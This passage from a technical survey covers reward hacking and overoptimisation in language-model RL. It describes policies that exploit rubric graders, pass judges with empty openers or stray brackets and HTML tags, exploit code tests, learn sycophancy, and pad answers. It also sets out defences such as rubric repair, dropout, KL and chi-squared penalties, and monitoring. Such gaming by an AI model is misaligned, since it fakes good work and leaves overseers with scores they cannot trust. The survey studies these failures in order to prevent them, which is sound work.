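| Same criteria in groups, each all or nothing | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one overall score from the grader | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Groups rewritten, each with a disqualifying fault | 35.0 | 36.8 |

The policy trained on the weighted sum answered the one-line prompt "My baby has a fever" with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria. Halving the length limit barely helped, so length alone wasn't the cause.

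Grouping criteria changes how much each one adds to the reward. In a weighted sum of three criteria worth one point each, meeting one adds a point regardless of the others. If the policy instead gets three points for meeting all three and nothing otherwise, and it meets each of the other two 10% of the time, then meeting the third adds only 3 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.03 points on average. If it meets each of the others 90% of the time, meeting the third adds 2.43. An isolated fact therefore earns almost nothing, while completing a nearly finished group earns a lot. The drawback is a weaker training signal. When all the criteria formed one group, about two-thirds of GRPO's rollout groups had identical rewards for every rollout in the group.

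None of these changes brought appropriateness back to 54.1. Imitating good responses from the same dataset, without reinforcement learning, raised it to 66.3, which suggests that the reward, not the prompts, caused the drop. The effect also varied by field. With weighted sums, appropriateness fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in creative and other writing.

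The same paper describes a check that could have predicted the result before any training. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical questions and scored them again. Naming an extra item without discussing it raised the weighted-sum reward by 7.3 points out of 100, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9 points.

### The self-internalisation gap

The exploitation rate needs three frontier models to grade every criterion at every checkpoint. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal for when to stop. They show the policy the rubric, sample ten responses to each of 300 prompts, and calculate how probable those responses are with and without the rubric in view:

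gap = average per token of (log probability without the rubric − log probability with it)

The gap is negative on average and approaches zero as the policy learns to write without the rubric what it would have written with it.

In all four runs, the gap closely tracked the panel's reward, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97, and came nearest to zero within 100 steps of the panel's peak. The training reward always peaked at or near the last checkpoint, so it never indicated an earlier stopping point. The practical gain from using the gap was small, though. In the medical runs with the weak grader, stopping by the gap lost at most 0.13% of the best panel reward, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% when stopping by the training reward.

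The gap also can't reveal a bad rubric, because a closing gap shows only that the policy is getting better at meeting the rubric's criteria. With the strong grader, the gap kept closing until the end of training, yet the panel liked that policy's answers less than the original's once it stopped using the rubrics.

### Graders that pass empty answers

Some grading errors are far cruder than misreading a compound criterion. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, describe a training run in which responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens because the policy had learned to write only an opener, such as "Solution" or "Thought process:". The grader, Qwen2.5-72B, passed these responses even though it was given the correct answer for comparison.

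They then tested ten such responses on a range of graders. On questions from many subjects, the response "Thought process:" passed 67% of the time with Qwen2.5-72B, 73% with Llama 3 70B, 29% with GPT-4o and 3.4% with OpenAI's o1. A single blank space passed 77% of the time with Llama 3 70B. Asking the grader to reason first or taking a majority vote didn't reliably help.

Graders can be trained to reject empty answers. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 model-written solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, labelled them as wrong and added them to 160,000 ordinary examples. The resulting 7-billion-parameter grader passed almost none of the empty answers and still agreed well with human judgements on real ones.

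These graders date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones are probably harder to fool with such simple tricks. But the test takes only minutes, and a program can reject empty answers before they reach the grader. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) lists subtler answers to try: one that discusses the method but never gives a result, one that is fluent but off topic, one that is confidently wrong, and one that avoids giving the answer while sounding authoritative.

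### Flawed tests in programming tasks

Replacing the model with a test suite removes these errors but introduces others. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) distinguishes false positives, where wrong code passes, from false negatives, where correct code fails. It treats reward hacking as a kind of false positive in which an agent deliberately exploits a leak, for example by finding the official fix online.

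False negatives matter more when the reward is all or nothing. *X-Coder* estimates that 5.27% of its automatically generated tests have the wrong expected answer. It rewards the share of tests passed, so a correct program loses about 5% of its reward, and much of that loss cancels when rollouts for the same problem are compared, because they all face the same tests. If the reward required passing all of 20 such tests, and their errors were independent, a correct program would fail 66% of the time. However, rewarding the share of tests passed also gives partial credit to code that handles only the easy cases.

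Designers increasingly ask a model to find the holes in a test suite and write new tests to close them. They need to run these tests before adding them, because a new test is worth keeping only if the correct solution passes it and the exploit fails it. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) found that the correct solution failed 61.9% of the repair tests that models wrote, so adding those tests would have penalized good code. The exploits need checking too, since in three of the 14 tasks that looked exploitable, the tests passed only with the correct fix.

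### Experiments with planted biases

In ordinary training, a model grader has many biases at once, and nobody knows when the policy starts to exploit one. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, solved this by planting a bias. The policy, Qwen3-4B, received an ordinary grader's score plus a bonus of 0.5 whenever a second grader detected a chosen feature: certain words, phrases of blessing, self-praise or a fixed layout. The researchers recorded the score and the bonus separately, so they could see when increases in the bonus began to lower the ordinary score.

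They tried all four features on instruction following and on medical questions, and the policy exploited six of the eight combinations. Exploitation began as early as step 68, for blessings in medical answers, and as late as step 478, for self-praise in instruction following. When it began depended roughly on how often the feature already appeared in good answers. Over the first 60 steps, the odds of finding self-praise in a good answer were only about half the odds for a bad one, so ordinary training worked against it at first. The words and blessings, by contrast, were about as common in good answers as in bad ones.

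How fast a shortcut spread after that seemed to depend on how easily the model could produce it. When asked directly, Qwen3-4B produced the fixed layout in 66% of attempts and the other features in at least 95%. The layout was also the only shortcut that spread slowly. Six runs with one small model can't establish either pattern firmly, but a designer can measure both quantities before training and use them to decide which suspected biases to fix first.

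A policy that learned self-praise on medical questions scored 36.1 on HealthBench, compared with 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without the bonus.

Wang, Hao and colleagues also built an agent that searches training logs for the start of exploitation. It sees the prompts, responses, rubrics and total scores, but not the separate bonus. It compares early responses with late ones, guesses at a shortcut, counts how often it occurs and narrows down the step where the count began to climb. Across the six runs, the best version's estimates were off by 20 steps on average. Two simpler monitors that examined each step in isolation missed three of the six cases. The agent hasn't been tested on real graders, which combine several biases, probably weaker ones.

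### Rubric Dropout

If the same criteria apply at every step, a policy that finds a shortcut to meeting one of them earns that reward every time. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo et al., 2026) therefore leaves out a random part of each rubric at every training step. All rollouts for a prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria, since otherwise a response could score higher just because its criteria were easier.

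They trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and used Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much, as the gold reward. Both graders scored the policy every 20 steps on benchmarks outside the training data. With full rubrics, the gold score on a hard part of HealthBench peaked at about step 240 and then fell, while the score from the training grader rose to 72%. The table gives gold scores, where "late" is the average over steps 400 to 600.

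| Criteria left out | HealthBench-Hard, peak | Late | ResearchQA, peak | Late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout slows the decline more than it raises the peak. With half the criteria left out, the score on ResearchQA, a benchmark of scientific questions, still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without dropout. For a team that stops training near the peak, the benefit of dropout would be much smaller than the difference in late scores. Leaving out 60% of the criteria did slightly worse than leaving out none.

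Averaged over random selections, and before GRPO standardises the rewards, dropout only multiplies each response's advantage by a constant. It also adds noise, which is greatest for a response that leads its group on a single criterion. Dropout therefore makes shortcuts slower to learn but still rewards them. Yang, Guo and colleagues offer this explanation as an intuition, not an established mechanism.

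Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If two criteria both reward a tidy layout and each has a 50% chance of being left out, both are left out only a quarter of the time. A variant called Block Dropout leaves out similar criteria together, which improved the gold score further in both fields at every model size. Giving more weight instead to the criteria that best separate the rollouts lowered the late score on HealthBench-Hard to 27.0.

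Dropout requires one changed line in the reward function and no extra grading. But both graders in these experiments used rubrics, so the results don't show whether readers would prefer the answers. Leaving out criteria also can't make up for one that nobody wrote.

### Attacking the rubric before training

Training needs thousands of rubrics, so models usually write them. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested such rubrics on questions that call for a conclusion the evidence can't support. One question asked for the exact probability that ivermectin prevents Covid-19, with evidence that included no prevention trials. On one criterion, the model-written rubric gave full marks for "0.0%", wrongly treating the lack of trials as evidence of no effect. An attacking model gave that answer and scored 100, while an honest answer scored 36.

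Rubrics from 11 models failed in this way on 8% to 26% of 150 tasks. For three of the models, the researchers added an instruction to reward faithful handling of the evidence, which cut failure rates on 45 harder tasks from 36% to 22%, 42% to 36%, and 67% to 49%. We can put little trust in the exact rates, because changing the model that checked for dishonesty moved one rate from 33% to 76%, even with the same rubrics and answers.

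In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use such attacks to repair rubrics. In their method, RubricArmor, one model writes an answer that should meet every criterion and still be bad. If the grader gives it full marks and a separate model confirms a serious defect, a repair model revises the rubric. The revision is kept only if the bad answer now loses marks and a reviewer finds the other valid criteria intact. The process repeats for up to seven rounds.

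For a question about the capital of France, the first rubric checked only that the answer was Paris, so an answer that placed Paris in Asia got full marks. The revised rubric also checked the continent, but no list of checks can anticipate every false statement. A general penalty for false claims covers more, but it works only when the grader can identify them accurately.

The repaired rubrics picked the better of two responses 77.1% of the time across nine test sets, compared with 70.1% for rubrics the same model wrote in one go and 74.0% for the best competing method. Accuracy fell to 71.7% when the attacker only described possible defects instead of writing out the bad answer. The rubrics hardly grew, from 4.4 to 4.7 criteria on one benchmark, so the gain came from better criteria.

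In reinforcement learning on three small models, RubricArmor gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons, though often by a small margin. It raised Qwen2.5-3B's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 15.6% to 24.3%, while the best alternative reached 22.8%. It raised Qwen3-4B's win rate from 40.0% to 42.4%, while the best alternative reached 42.2%. Yang, Zhang and colleagues didn't track exploitation during training, so the evidence that the repaired rubrics resist it is indirect.

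### Rewriting a bad rubric

A designer can do the same by hand for a prompt that matters. This rubric for the warfarin question looks reasonable:

1. Says not to take ibuprofen, explains that it makes bleeding more likely with warfarin, and suggests paracetamol (4 points)
2. Covers possible causes of the headache (2 points)
3. Describes other ways to relieve a headache (2 points)
4. Is thorough and well organised (2 points)

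The table shows the points that four answers receive after each change. The direct answer takes three sentences to give the advice in the first criterion. The long guide gives the same advice at the end of 800 words about headaches. The careless answer is as short as the direct one but says to take as much paracetamol as you need. The unsafe guide is long, mentions bleeding and concludes that ibuprofen is fine. Dividing the points by the total weight would not change the order of the answers.

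| Answer | Original | Split | With penalties | With cap | After the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Long guide | 10 | 10 | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| Careless | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | −2 |
| Unsafe guide | 6 or 10 | 6 | −2 | −8 | −8 |

The original rubric scores both guides above the direct answer. The unsafe guide gets 10 points if the grader decides that mentioning bleeding meets the whole first criterion.

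Splitting that criterion into three questions makes this mistake less likely. The grader answers each question separately, and a program awards the 4 points only if all three answers are yes. If each part earned its own points, the unsafe guide would get some points for mentioning bleeding. This method combines ideas from two papers, neither of which tested the combination. RubricArmor adds up the scores for its separate criteria, and *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* asks the grader for one verdict per group.

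The rubric then subtracts 6 points if an answer says or implies that ibuprofen is safe with warfarin, and 2 points if its first two sentences don't answer the question. Criteria 2 to 4 can add at most 6 points in total, so extra material can no longer outweigh the penalty for the dangerous claim. Wording each penalty as a fault for the grader to look for helps, because "yes" then always means the fault is present.

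The long guide still scores highest, so the points for completeness need a cap. Criteria 2 to 4 now share a single point, which an answer gets only if it has earned the first 4 points. The right cap depends on the question. Someone who asks for an overview of a research field wants breadth, and on ResearchQA the grouped rubrics in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* did slightly worse than a plain sum.

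The last step is to look for weak answers that score well. *Rubricon* (2026) includes a prompt that asks a model for the weakest plausible answer that still satisfies every criterion. Here the model might well produce the careless answer, which scores the same as the direct one. Too much paracetamol can cause fatal liver damage, so the rubric needs another penalty of 6 points for encouraging doses above the limit on the packet. The designer should then rescore the direct answer to check that it keeps its 4 points, and leave the total unclipped so that the unsafe guide still ranks below the careless answer.

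Another round would probably reveal another gap. For example, none of the criteria covers recent head injuries, and a headache after a blow to the head is an emergency for someone on warfarin. A doctor would probably find that gap before an attacking model did.

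## Limiting how hard the reward is optimised

A repaired reward still has flaws, and longer training gives a policy more chances to exploit them. The designer therefore also has to decide how far to optimise. Quality usually rises at first and then falls, so the designer needs to know where the decline begins and whether it can be delayed.

### Measuring the turn

Finding the point where further optimisation starts to make responses worse would take a huge number of human judgements, so Gao and colleagues replaced the raters with a gold reward model of 6 billion parameters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these pairs and kept the rest for testing. They then optimised a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using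 best-of-n sampling in some experiments and PPO without a KL penalty in others, and tracked the gold score.

Two formulas fitted the results. In both, d is the square root of the KL divergence from the reference policy:

- best-of-n: gold score = d(a − b·d)
- reinforcement learning: gold score = d(a − b·log d)

We write a and b for the constants that the original paper calls α and β, to avoid confusing its β, which is fitted to a curve, with the KL coefficient. The constants differ between the two methods and between reward models. Scores are measured in standard deviations of the gold score, with the reference policy at zero.

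For best-of-n, the KL divergence depends only on n and equals log n − (n − 1)/n. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000 (a divergence of about 6), and the formula then predicted the results up to n = 60,000 (about 10). The formula for reinforcement learning can't hold for very short runs because its slope at d = 0 is infinite. They kept it because the alternatives they tried extrapolated worse or needed an extra constant.

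### Where the curves peak

The best-of-n curve has a slope of a − 2b·d, so it peaks at d = a/(2b), where the gold score is a²/(4b). The reinforcement learning curve has a slope of a − b − b·log d, so it peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1), where the gold score is b·d.

Suppose a is 0.6 and b is 0.15 for best-of-n. The gold score then peaks at 0.6, where d = 2 and the KL divergence is 4, which corresponds to choosing among about 147 responses. For reinforcement learning with a = 0.3 and b = 0.1, the gold score peaks at 0.74, where d = 7.4 and the KL divergence is 55. These constants are invented, but Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n and reached a somewhat higher peak. A KL budget that suits one method is therefore a poor guide to the budget for the other.

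Dividing each curve by its own peak removes the constants. If x is d divided by the value of d at the peak, the gold score as a share of its peak is x(2 − x) for best-of-n and x(1 − log x) for reinforcement learning.

| KL divergence compared with the peak | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 75% | 85% |
| Half | 91% | 95% |
| Equal | 100% | 100% |
| Twice | 83% | 92% |
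| Four times | 0% | 61% |

Missing the peak by a factor of two does fairly little harm. Overshooting does more harm than undershooting by the same factor, so a designer who is unsure should stop early.

The peak of a reinforcement learning run is harder to predict because its position depends exponentially on a/b. In the example, lowering b from 0.1 to 0.08 moves the peak from a KL divergence of 55 to 245. This sensitivity also helps explain why larger reward models are worth having. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, b fell smoothly as the proxy reward model grew, while a hardly changed.

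Increasing the policy's size made less difference. The policy with 6 billion parameters improved less than the smaller one because it started with a higher gold score, but its score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Gao and colleagues tested only these two sizes.

Direct preference methods also suffer from over-optimisation, even though they have no separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using three such methods and seven values of β. GPT-4 compared their summaries with those in the dataset. As KL divergence grew, the win rate rose and then fell. With small values of β, most runs did best after a quarter of one pass through the data.

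The formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates too, although a quadratic in d fitted about equally well. Larger models were less prone to overoptimisation here, whereas Gao and colleagues' larger policies were not. This is probably because the policy doubles as the reward model in a direct method, so enlarging one enlarges the other. IPO, which replaces the usual loss with a quadratic one, was also less prone to overoptimisation, and its largest model showed little or no decline. Correcting for length did not prevent overoptimisation. Neither the training loss nor accuracy on preference pairs predicted the win rate among models of the same size, so a designer can't use them to decide when to stop training.

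### What more comparisons buy

Gao and colleagues' reward models, whatever their size, did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons didn't help, but training on 8,000 different ones helped a lot. The threshold may not apply to newer models. Gao and colleagues also note that some of OpenAI's internal results conflicted with their finding that larger reward models don't need fewer comparisons to clearly beat chance.

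Above the threshold more data always helped, but they found no clean formula for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly as

√(min(log M, K))

They treat the gold reward of each possible response as an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The best of m such draws lies about σ√(2 log m) above the average. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses and give no information about any others, so they can't support a gain of much more than σ√(2 log 2M). A policy with a KL budget of K also can't gain more than σ√(2K), and the smaller of the two limits applies. If only a fraction p of the responses in the data is relevant to a given prompt, pM replaces M.

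To test this, they used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They optimised by best-of-n, with n up to 8,192, and by applying the tilting formula to the same sampled responses. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels and best-of-n, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M.

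That is good evidence of steeply diminishing returns but weaker evidence for the square root, because log M alone explained 99.0% and did slightly better than √(log M) when the labels were noisy. Aouad and colleagues enlarged the dataset by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the results don't show what more comparisons on the same prompts would do. They did not train a policy or use human preferences.

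If the law holds and p is 1, going from 10,000 to 20,000 comparisons raises the ceiling by 3.7%, and going from 100,000 to a million raises it by 9.5%. The KL budget should grow by the same amount as log(pM), so ten times as many comparisons support 2.3 more nats of KL divergence, whatever p is. For best-of-n, this is about ten times the n. Nobody knows p in practice, so this rule can be used to adjust an existing budget but not to set an absolute one.

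A designer can tell which limit applies from the gold score at the end of optimisation. If the score is still rising, the budget is better spent on more optimisation; if it has already peaked, on labels or a better reward model.

The law assumes that the designer chooses the pairs without knowing anything about their rewards. Comparisons that target a known exploit, or that come from the current policy, may be worth much more than these percentages indicate. Gao and colleagues extend their formula to this case. If the designer covers distance d in k equal stages and trains a new reward model before each, the final gold score rises by b·d·log k. In the reinforcement learning example, two stages would raise the score from 0.74 to 1.25. This assumes that a and b stay the same in every stage and that the distances add up, but Gao and colleagues did not test either assumption.

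### Is a KL penalty more than early stopping?

Gao and colleagues also ran PPO with several values of the KL coefficient. At any given KL divergence, the penalty raised the proxy score, but the gold score was the same for every coefficient. A larger coefficient only made the run settle closer to the reference policy, much as stopping it earlier would have.

Fu and colleagues found that raising β from 0.01 to 0.1 improved the win rate in their PPO runs. This doesn't necessarily contradict the finding above, because they compared runs after the same amount of training, while Gao and colleagues compared them at the same KL divergence. After two passes through the data, the run with the smaller β had probably reached a much higher KL divergence. If it was already past its peak, a larger β would have helped even if it worked exactly like early stopping. According to the table above, a run that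 ends at four times the peak's KL divergence keeps only 61% of the best gain.

So the two results are compatible, and Fu and colleagues' result doesn't show that a penalty raises the best quality a run can reach. Gao and colleagues' null result isn't conclusive either. They warn that it could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, and PPO already limits how far each update moves from the previous policy. That built-in limit seemed to cause less overoptimisation than an explicit KL penalty did, and they couldn't explain why.

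With a penalty, extra steps do less harm once the run has settled, whereas early stopping only works if someone monitors the run. Choosing the penalty's weight, β, still requires a gold measure, and without one a good choice depends on luck.

### When a small KL divergence gives no protection

A KL penalty protects quality only if bad policies are far from the reference policy. When the reward has heavy tails, they may be close to it, as described in the first section. Kwa and colleagues construct a policy that is almost the same as the reference policy but produces extremely high-scoring responses slightly more often.

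Suppose that, for any large t, a fraction 1/t³ of the reference policy's responses have a reward above t. A policy that produces responses with rewards above 1,000 in 1% of cases gains at least 10 points of average reward from them, with a KL divergence from the reference policy of about 0.15. A policy that produces responses with rewards above 10,000 in 0.1% of cases also gains at least 10 points, with a divergence of 0.02. With a light tail, where the fraction above t is e^(−t), both policies would need a KL divergence of about 10.

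Kwa and colleagues searched for such responses with Starling 7B, an open reward model. The best text they found was so improbable that using it for 1% of responses would produce a KL divergence of 13 and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. They found no sign that this failure is easy to reach, though they searched only a tiny part of the possible texts. A bounded reward rules the failure out, but it can also hide how much is at stake. For example, an agent that trades shares needs to distinguish a large loss from a ruinous one.

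A more ordinary problem is that averaging the KL divergence over prompts can hide a large change on a few of them. Suppose a policy changes its behaviour on only one prompt in a thousand, where it now always gives a harmful answer that used to have a probability of one in a million. The KL divergence is 13.8 on that prompt, but the average over all prompts is 0.014. Gao and colleagues make the general point that a small, well-targeted change can alter behaviour substantially while adding little KL divergence, whereas other changes add to the divergence without affecting either score.

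Small changes to each action can also add up over a long task. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) trained a policy to give insulin to simulated diabetes patients, using a proxy reward that put too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step looked close to the reference policy, but its patients' glucose levels drifted far outside the healthy range. They propose comparing how often the two policies reach each situation, as well as what they do there.

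With a KL penalty on actions alone, the true reward was about −73,400, close to the reference policy's −72,600. A penalty on situations and actions together raised it to −48,900. The two penalties are equivalent for a chatbot that gives a single answer, but they differ for an agent that uses tools or talks over many turns, where the environment responds to what the agent does.

### A penalty that grows faster

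Laidlaw and colleagues also propose replacing KL divergence with chi-squared divergence:

χ² = average of (new probability / old probability − 1)

The KL and chi-squared divergences are both averages over the responses that the new policy produces. A response that has become 100 times as likely as it was under the reference policy counts as log 100 = 4.6 in the KL average and as 99 in the chi-squared average. Even a tiny coefficient on the chi-squared divergence therefore discourages the new policy from relying on responses that the reference policy almost never gave.

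Limiting the χ² divergence from the reference policy also works for most heavy-tailed rewards. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a policy's gain in average reward can't exceed s√χ², where s is the standard deviation of the reward under the reference policy and χ² is the divergence. As long as s is finite, a policy can't gain a large amount of reward without a large divergence.

Laidlaw and colleagues derive a guarantee from the correlation ρ between the proxy and the true reward on the reference policy's own responses. With both rewards measured in standard deviations,

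true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²) · χ²)) / ρ

Maximising the right-hand side is the same as subtracting s√(1 − ρ²) · √χ² from the proxy reward, so the correlation determines the coefficient.

In Gans's example from the first section, a rare bad response has the highest reward by 0.02, and the correlation between reward and acceptability is 0.88. With a KL penalty, the bad response becomes more common than the good one once β falls below about 0.006. With the chi-squared penalty and the coefficient above, the ideal policy gives the good response 95% of the time and the bad one 5%, for an average acceptability of 0.875. A KL penalty with a well-chosen β does nearly as well, at about 0.86. The main benefit of the chi-squared penalty is that it comes with a rule for setting the coefficient, but the rule requires the correlation, which the designer can estimate only with a gold measure.

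The language model experiment supports the same conclusion. Laidlaw and colleagues used a larger reward model as the true reward and ran each setting with five random seeds.

| Penalty | Median true reward | Standard deviation across seeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.16 | 0.80 |
| KL, best coefficient | 16.81 | 0.27 |
| Chi-squared, best coefficient | 16.94 | 0.07 |
| Reference policy, untrained | 16.37 | 0 |

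Having some penalty matters enormously here, and the choice between the two matters little. The chi-squared runs did vary less.

### Changing the updates

Other methods leave the distance from the reference policy free and try to keep training in regions where the reward is accurate. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, maximise

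E[r(x, y)] − γ · ‖gradient of E[r(x, y)]‖²

where γ sets the strength of the penalty. The gradient measures how sharply the average reward changes when the policy's parameters change, so the penalty favours policies on a broad plateau over policies on a narrow spike. The idea is that true quality rarely jumps when a response changes slightly. If adding a stray bracket raises the score a lot, the score is probably wrong. The proof behind this assumes continuous actions and a smooth true reward, which text doesn't strictly satisfy, so the case for the method rests on experiments.

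The method estimates the effect of the penalty by computing the gradient, moving the parameters slightly along it and computing the gradient again. In one setup, this raised the update time from 60 to 150 milliseconds, a small increase compared with the 7.4 seconds spent generating the responses.

The table gives win rates on AlpacaFarm's general instructions, and accuracy on school mathematics problems when the reward came from a small model acting as judge. All figures are percentages, and the columns show policy size.

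| Method | AlpacaFarm, 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | Mathematics, 0.5B | 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 12.8 | 21.7 | 44.2 | 20.7 | 1.9 |
| KL penalty | 16.9 | 27.6 | 52.8 | 24.2 | 55.5 |
| Gradient penalty | 18.5 | 29.2 | 59.2 | 41.0 | 67.8 |

Without a penalty, the mathematics policy learned to get undeserved high scores from the judge by adding extra brackets and invented HTML tags. The gradient penalty is well suited to preventing this kind of exploit, because a few odd symbols change the score abruptly. It should help less when the reward's error is smooth, as when the score rises gradually with length or flattery. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that the method could favour a flat but wrong maximum, although they didn't see this happen.

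They also tested reference resets, which replace the reference policy with the current policy at intervals, as DeepSeek did for R1-Zero. In theory, the ideal policy after i resets is the same as under an ordinary KL penalty of β/i. In practice, no value of β matched the resets, which suggests that how the policy is trained can matter as well as how far it moves from the original reference. A summarisation policy with 1 billion parameters beat the reference summaries 78.1% of the time with resets and 62.2% with a tuned, ordinary KL penalty. For one larger policy, the two methods did about equally well, at 82.0% and 82.5%. The resets worked best when each stage continued well after the reward had stopped rising, since only then did the gradient shrink and the reward model become more accurate on the policy's responses.

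The weighting by Ono and colleagues can be compared more directly with early stopping. It gives a rollout less weight if a small change to the reward model would reverse that rollout's update. In an ordinary run with their smallest summarisation policy, the gold reward peaked at a KL divergence of about 100 and then fell. Even stopping at that peak would have given a lower gold reward than running the weighted version to the end. The weighting added almost nothing to the running time. Its advantage was largest with 116,000 preference pairs, the smallest dataset they tried, and shrank as the reward model got more data. The weighting still needs a KL penalty.

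### Small n

Unlike the other methods, best-of-n sampling can make a response at most n times as likely, however high its reward, because it can only choose from the n samples. In the running example, where 1% of responses are nonsense with the top score, best-of-4 returns nonsense 3.9% of the time, best-of-16 15% and best-of-64 47%. The tilting formula with β = 0.5 gives nonsense 99% of the time.

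Gao and colleagues print the winning answers to one riddle: "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 was a sponge. The best of 100 was a muddled sentence about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 compared with the sponge's 0.23, and a gold score of −0.34 compared with 0.48. (The best of 30,000 was a pothole, which the gold model scored above the sponge, so the gold model isn't a perfect judge of riddles either.)

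Keeping n small is therefore a safe way to use a reward model that the designer doesn't fully trust. The drawbacks are that each answer requires generating n responses, and that the gain is small if good responses are rare.

### Stopping on a gold measure

Each of these methods has an adjustable strength, and the experiments chose it using information that ordinary training doesn't supply. Ono and colleagues chose their settings by the gold win rate. Ackermann and colleagues searched for the best strength of each penalty on AlpacaFarm and also used the win rate to decide when to stop training. Laidlaw and colleagues report the coefficient that gave the highest true reward. A designer without a gold measure can't count on the same results from any of these methods.

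The simplest approach is to save checkpoints, score each one with a gold measure on the same prompts and keep the best. The measure has to be independent of the proxy, so a larger reward model trained on the same comparisons is a poor choice.

The measure is also noisy. Fu and colleagues judged each checkpoint on 256 prompts, which gives a standard error of about 3 percentage points for a win rate near 50%. A 2-point lead over the previous checkpoint is therefore very weak evidence of improvement. When several checkpoints are this close, the earliest is the best choice, because the curves fall more steeply past the peak than they rise just before it. The designer should score the chosen checkpoint again on new prompts, since the best of ten noisy scores is usually too high.

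## Detecting a degenerate optimum and repairing it

A designer can use a gold measure to choose which checkpoint to keep, but not to identify the exploit or the part of the reward that caused it. To find those, the designer needs to monitor several signs that are easier to measure during training and trace the bad behavior back to its source. OpenAI has described doing this twice, for an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and for a series of models that kept mentioning goblins.

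### What to watch during training

Training dashboards usually plot the proxy reward and the KL divergence. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) points out that these two curves can't reveal overoptimisation, and that production teams often leave out the gold evaluation or run it only on the final checkpoint. A fuller routine would check for the following signs.

| Sign | Pattern | What it suggests | Evidence that it warns early |
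|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy and gold reward | Proxy rises while gold falls | Overoptimisation | Strong, but quality is already falling |
| Each reward component | Total rises while one component falls | An easy requirement is crowding out a hard one | Clear in the mathematics runs described earlier |
| Length | Responses grow with no gain in gold reward | Padding | Fair for padding, poor for other exploits |
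| Repetition | Phrases recur within a response | An exploit if the reward is high, an optimiser fault if it is low | Mostly judgement |
| Diversity | Answers to different prompts become alike | A template that scores well on any prompt | Mostly judgement |
| Word frequencies | A word becomes far more common than under the reference policy | A verbal tic in the reward or the data | One good case, the goblins |
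| Samples read by people | Readers dislike something that no metric covers | A missing objective | One good case, the GPT-4o update |

For rubrics, the exploitation rate described earlier is a more precise version of the first row.

How often to run the gold evaluation depends on the exploit. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tracked proxy reward and true performance while training Llama 3.1-8B with PPO. On sycophancy, the two rose together for a long time before separating. On length, performance peaked early and then declined. On programming tasks, the policy learned to exploit the tests, and performance soon collapsed to below its starting level. An evaluation every few hundred steps could easily miss a collapse like that. In the mathematics run with equal weights, accuracy fell by two-thirds in five steps.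 It therefore makes sense to log the signs that are easy to compute at every step and run the gold evaluation at regular intervals.

Counting words is easy but requires a lot of text. Suppose a word appears in one of every 1,000 responses and becomes 175% more common, as "goblin" did in ChatGPT. In 10,000 responses from each model, the count rises from about 10 to about 27, a difference of nearly three standard errors. If a monitor tracks 20,000 words, roughly 40 would jump that much by chance, so this one would be hard to pick out. With 100,000 responses from each model, the difference is nine standard errors, too large to confuse with those chance jumps.

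Reading the responses with the highest proxy reward, and those whose reward has risen most since training began, is a more efficient way to find a rare fault than reading random samples. Someone reading at random would need about 3,000 responses to have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that occurs in one response out of 1,000. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a study of models that take images as well as text, supports reading the responses whose reward has risen most. In one run with a 2-billion-parameter model, the reward kept rising while correctness fell, and the rate of reward hacking reached 42.6%. The rate was higher still among samples that scored higher than the starting model's. Comparing responses with the starting model's also helps to show whether training created the fault or the starting model already had it.

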